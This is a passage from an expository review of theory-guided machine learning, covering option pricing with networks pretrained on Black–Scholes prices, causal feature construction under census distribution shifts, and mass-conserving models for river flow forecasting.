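These experiments can't show that a structural model would help with a real economy. The same equations generate the training data and the correct answers, so the theory is never wrong. The four extra policies include the one in the test, so the fall from 2.913 to 0.297 measures the value of having data on a policy, not an ability to extrapolate to a new one. Xu acknowledges both points and notes that the experiments lack a comparison with equally varied data from a source without economic theory. Without that comparison, nobody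 can tell how much of the gain came from the economics and how much from the variety.

An economist with a perfectly correct structural model could forecast with it directly. Training a network on the model's output is more interesting when the model is wrong and real data can correct its errors.

### Learning option prices from a wrong formula

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price on a future date. The Black–Scholes formula of 1973 calculates the option's value from six inputs, including the current price, the fixed price and the volatility. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula partly because market prices clearly contradict its assumption that volatility is constant.

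They trained a network on 800,000 simulated Black–Scholes prices, along with the formula's sensitivity to changes in the share index and in volatility. For each quarter from 2001 to early 2023, they fine-tuned this pretrained network on three months of real prices for S&P 500 index options and tested it on the next three months. The network could also use ten inputs that are not in the formula, such as recent returns and trading volume.

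Errors are measured in implied volatility, the volatility at which Black–Scholes gives a particular price. If the market price corresponds to 20% and the model's price to 24%, the error is 4 percentage points. The table gives the average of the quarterly median errors.

| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on Black–Scholes, then real data | 3.9 |
| No theory, starting from last quarter's network | 4.1 |
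| Pretraining on price limits only, then real data | 6.6 |
| No pretraining, only the formula's six inputs | 7.0 |
| No theory, all real data since 2000 | 7.6 |
| Linear correction of Black–Scholes errors | 8.0 |
| Penalty for departing from Black–Scholes | 9.8 |
| Simulated and real data mixed together | 11.2 |
| No theory, last three months of data | 12.2 |
| Heston model | 34.0 |

The pretrained network beat both pure approaches in every quarter. The purely structural competitor was a 1993 model by Steven Heston that allows volatility to vary. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor forecasts partly to the instability of its parameters over time. They don't report how well Black–Scholes does alone, so the 34 points may reflect the weaknesses of Heston's model more than those of structural models in general.

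Theory looks less essential in the second row of the table, where a network trained without Black–Scholes did almost as well by keeping what it had learned in earlier quarters. It was visibly worse for the first eight to ten years and then caught up. In this market, the formula roughly substituted for a decade of data, which would be valuable for a new financial product but much less so for an old one.

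The "price limits" are much weaker than the formula. They only rule out option prices so low or so high that someone could make a riskless profit. Pretraining on random prices within those limits still achieved about two thirds of the full improvement over the network without theory. In the lottery example, a basic bound on sensible answers also provided much of the benefit of expected utility theory.

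The comparison may be unfair to penalties because it is unclear whether $\lambda$ was tuned. In the main text, $\lambda$ is set from the amounts of simulated and real data to avoid extensive tuning, but the appendix describes a search for good weights. Chen and colleagues did test ideal tuning for mixed data. When they chose the best mixture for each quarter after seeing the test results, the error fell to 4.2 points, compared with 10.9 when they used the previous quarter's best mixture. The right amount of theory changed too quickly to be set in advance, and fine-tuning came close to that amount without a search.

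*Bridging Structured Knowledge and Data* (2026), which presents a competing method, objects that pretraining is laborious and that networks may forget the theory when training moves on to real data. Chen and colleagues pretrain only once and update the network in small steps to limit forgetting. In their results, errors rose when the steps were much larger or smaller than the best size.

### Turbulent markets

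The pretrained network's advantage was larger when volatility had been high, when volatility had risen since the training months, and when an option's inputs were unlike those in the training data. However, these conditions and the option's characteristics together explained less than 2% of the variation in the advantage. The advantage was about two points smaller for options expiring within a week, for which Black–Scholes is especially inaccurate.

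Chen and colleagues retrained both networks from different random starting points. For the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, the middle half of the results spanned 13.5 points for the network without theory and 0.7 points for the pretrained one. But the pretrained network's error that quarter was still 17.5 points, more than four times its average.

When Chen and colleagues limited the pretrained network to the formula's six inputs, its average error over the whole period barely changed, from 3.9 to 4.0 points, but its error in the same crisis quarter jumped from 17.5 to 43.8. They suggest that the missing inputs contained information about stressed markets. The network without pretraining did better with six inputs, both on average and in the crisis, because it had been overfitting to the other ten. So the restriction helped by reducing overfitting, but was harmful once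 pretraining had dealt with that problem.

A small simulation shows how wrong a theory can be before it does harm. The true relation is

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

and the theory multiplies the last product by $1 - m$, so at $m = 1$ it misses the interaction entirely. With 100 noisy cases, pretraining on the theory helped at every value of $m$. With more data or less noise, it did harm when $m$ was close to 1. Chen and colleagues then trained the networks on cases near the centre and tested them further out. There pretraining helped more, and a badly wrong theory did harm only in the setting with 1,000 cases and little noise. This is the test of misspecification that DSGE-Gym lacks, although real theories can be wrong in ways that a single missing term doesn't capture.

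### Causes as hints for building new inputs

*CAFE*, the input-building method from the tabular comparisons, starts with an algorithm that estimates a causal graph and sorts the original inputs into direct causes, indirect causes and everything else. Software agents then choose a group and an operation, such as a logarithm or a product, and test the new input. Their reward depends mainly on whether accuracy improves on held-out data. An improvement counts for 50% more if it comes entirely from direct causes and 10% more if it comes entirely from inputs with no causal role, so the reward favours causes but the agents can use any input.

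Unlike the other designs here, this one uses a graph produced by an algorithm rather than specified by people. The difference is serious, especially because Nastl and Hardt found that such algorithms rarely identified causes in similar data.

The data for the natural shifts come from US census surveys. The table gives F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases, first in the original population and then in the new one. GRFG is a similar method that ignores causes.

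| Task and shift | Original inputs | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 → 0.688 | 0.812 → 0.633 | 0.799 → 0.737 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 → 0.666 | 0.750 → 0.392 | 0.804 → 0.765 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 → 0.597 | 0.757 → 0.371 | 0.789 → 0.721 |

In the two moves between states, CAFE scored slightly lower than the original inputs in the source state (by 0.012 and 0.005) and clearly higher in the new state (by 0.049 and 0.099). In the move between years, it scored higher in both years. GRFG did worse than the original inputs in all three new populations, although the paper's text mentions only two.

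It isn't clear that causality produced these gains. Causal groups scored 5% to 12% higher than random groups of the same size, but the paper reports that comparison for ordinary test data and not for the census shifts.

The controlled shifts are harder to interpret. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs, CAFE's performance fell by 22% at the highest noise level, compared with 54% to 61% for three rival methods. Cubes and exponentials magnify noise, and CAFE's reward discourages complicated formulas, so it may have been more robust just because its formulas were simpler. The comparison also omits the original inputs.

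In two further tests, the researchers deliberately violated the assumptions. In a dataset with known causes, CAFE's advantage over GRFG was 4.3% after they removed one cause and 1.2% after they removed three. When they changed the relation between causes and outcome, the advantage persisted under small and moderate changes but disappeared under the largest, as the theory of mechanism shift would predict.

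### Conserving water in river forecasts

Physical laws should be the best case for hard constraints. An economic theory is always somewhat wrong, but water that falls on a river basin has to flow out, evaporate or stay there. Hydrologists can build this rule into a model that forecasts river flow from the weather, or they can use an ordinary LSTM without it.

An accurate LSTM can still get the physics wrong. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) describes one that reproduced observed flows well but did not conserve water. Above a certain level of winter precipitation, it forecast less flow during the snowmelt as precipitation increased, even though more snow should produce more meltwater.

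*MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced an LSTM whose memory cells act as water stores. Water that enters a store has to stay there or leave, so the network can't create or destroy it. The model was slightly less accurate overall than the ordinary LSTM, but more accurate than any other mass-conserving model in the comparison. On the highest 2% of flows in each basin, it did significantly better than all the other models, including the ordinary LSTM.

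That looks like the trade-off people hope for, a small loss in ordinary conditions and a gain in extreme ones. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) later tested rarer floods, which many hydrologists feared LSTMs would fail to predict. The LSTM predicted these floods less accurately with the conservation rule than without it, though both versions remained relatively accurate compared with a traditional conceptual model and the US National Water Model, even when the training period contained no extreme events. Both results can be right, because the highest 2% of flows occur on about seven days in an average year, so most of them are not rare floods.

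A physical law can be true and still make forecasts worse when imposed on a model. The law holds for the actual water, but the model receives only measurements, so the constraint can be misspecified for the data. Suppose a storm drops 100 mm of rain on a basin, the gauges record 70 mm, and 80 mm reaches the river. A model that conserves the recorded rain can't forecast 80 mm unless it already had water stored. An ordinary LSTM can learn that gauges tend to miss rain in heavy storms and forecast more flow than the records seem to allow.

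Enforcing the constraint may also be unnecessary for some purposes. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) compared the water entering and leaving river basins over nine years. The two amounts matched about as closely with an unconstrained LSTM's predictions as with river gauge measurements or a physical model's predictions. The physical model is an imperfect standard because some of its settings let water escape underground. A model that balances water over nine years may also still respond incorrectly to a single snowy winter.

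Hybrid models impose structure less directly. A network sets the parameters of a simple model of water stores, and the stores' equations then produce the flow. Liang describes similar economic models, in which machine learning estimates the ingredients and theory determines how they combine. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrids with LSTMs and process-based models on extreme events. The hybrids performed about as well as the LSTM in most cases, but in the most extreme cases they had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peak flows.

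An upper limit on the LSTM's forecasts may explain the difference in peaks. A standard LSTM forecasts flow as $b + \sum_j w_j h_j$, where each $h_j$ lies between −1 and 1 and training fixes $b$ and the weights $w_j$. Its forecast can therefore never exceed $b + \sum_j |w_j|$, however much rain falls. A model whose water store has no fixed capacity has no such limit, so it can still forecast a larger flood for a storm larger than any in the records.
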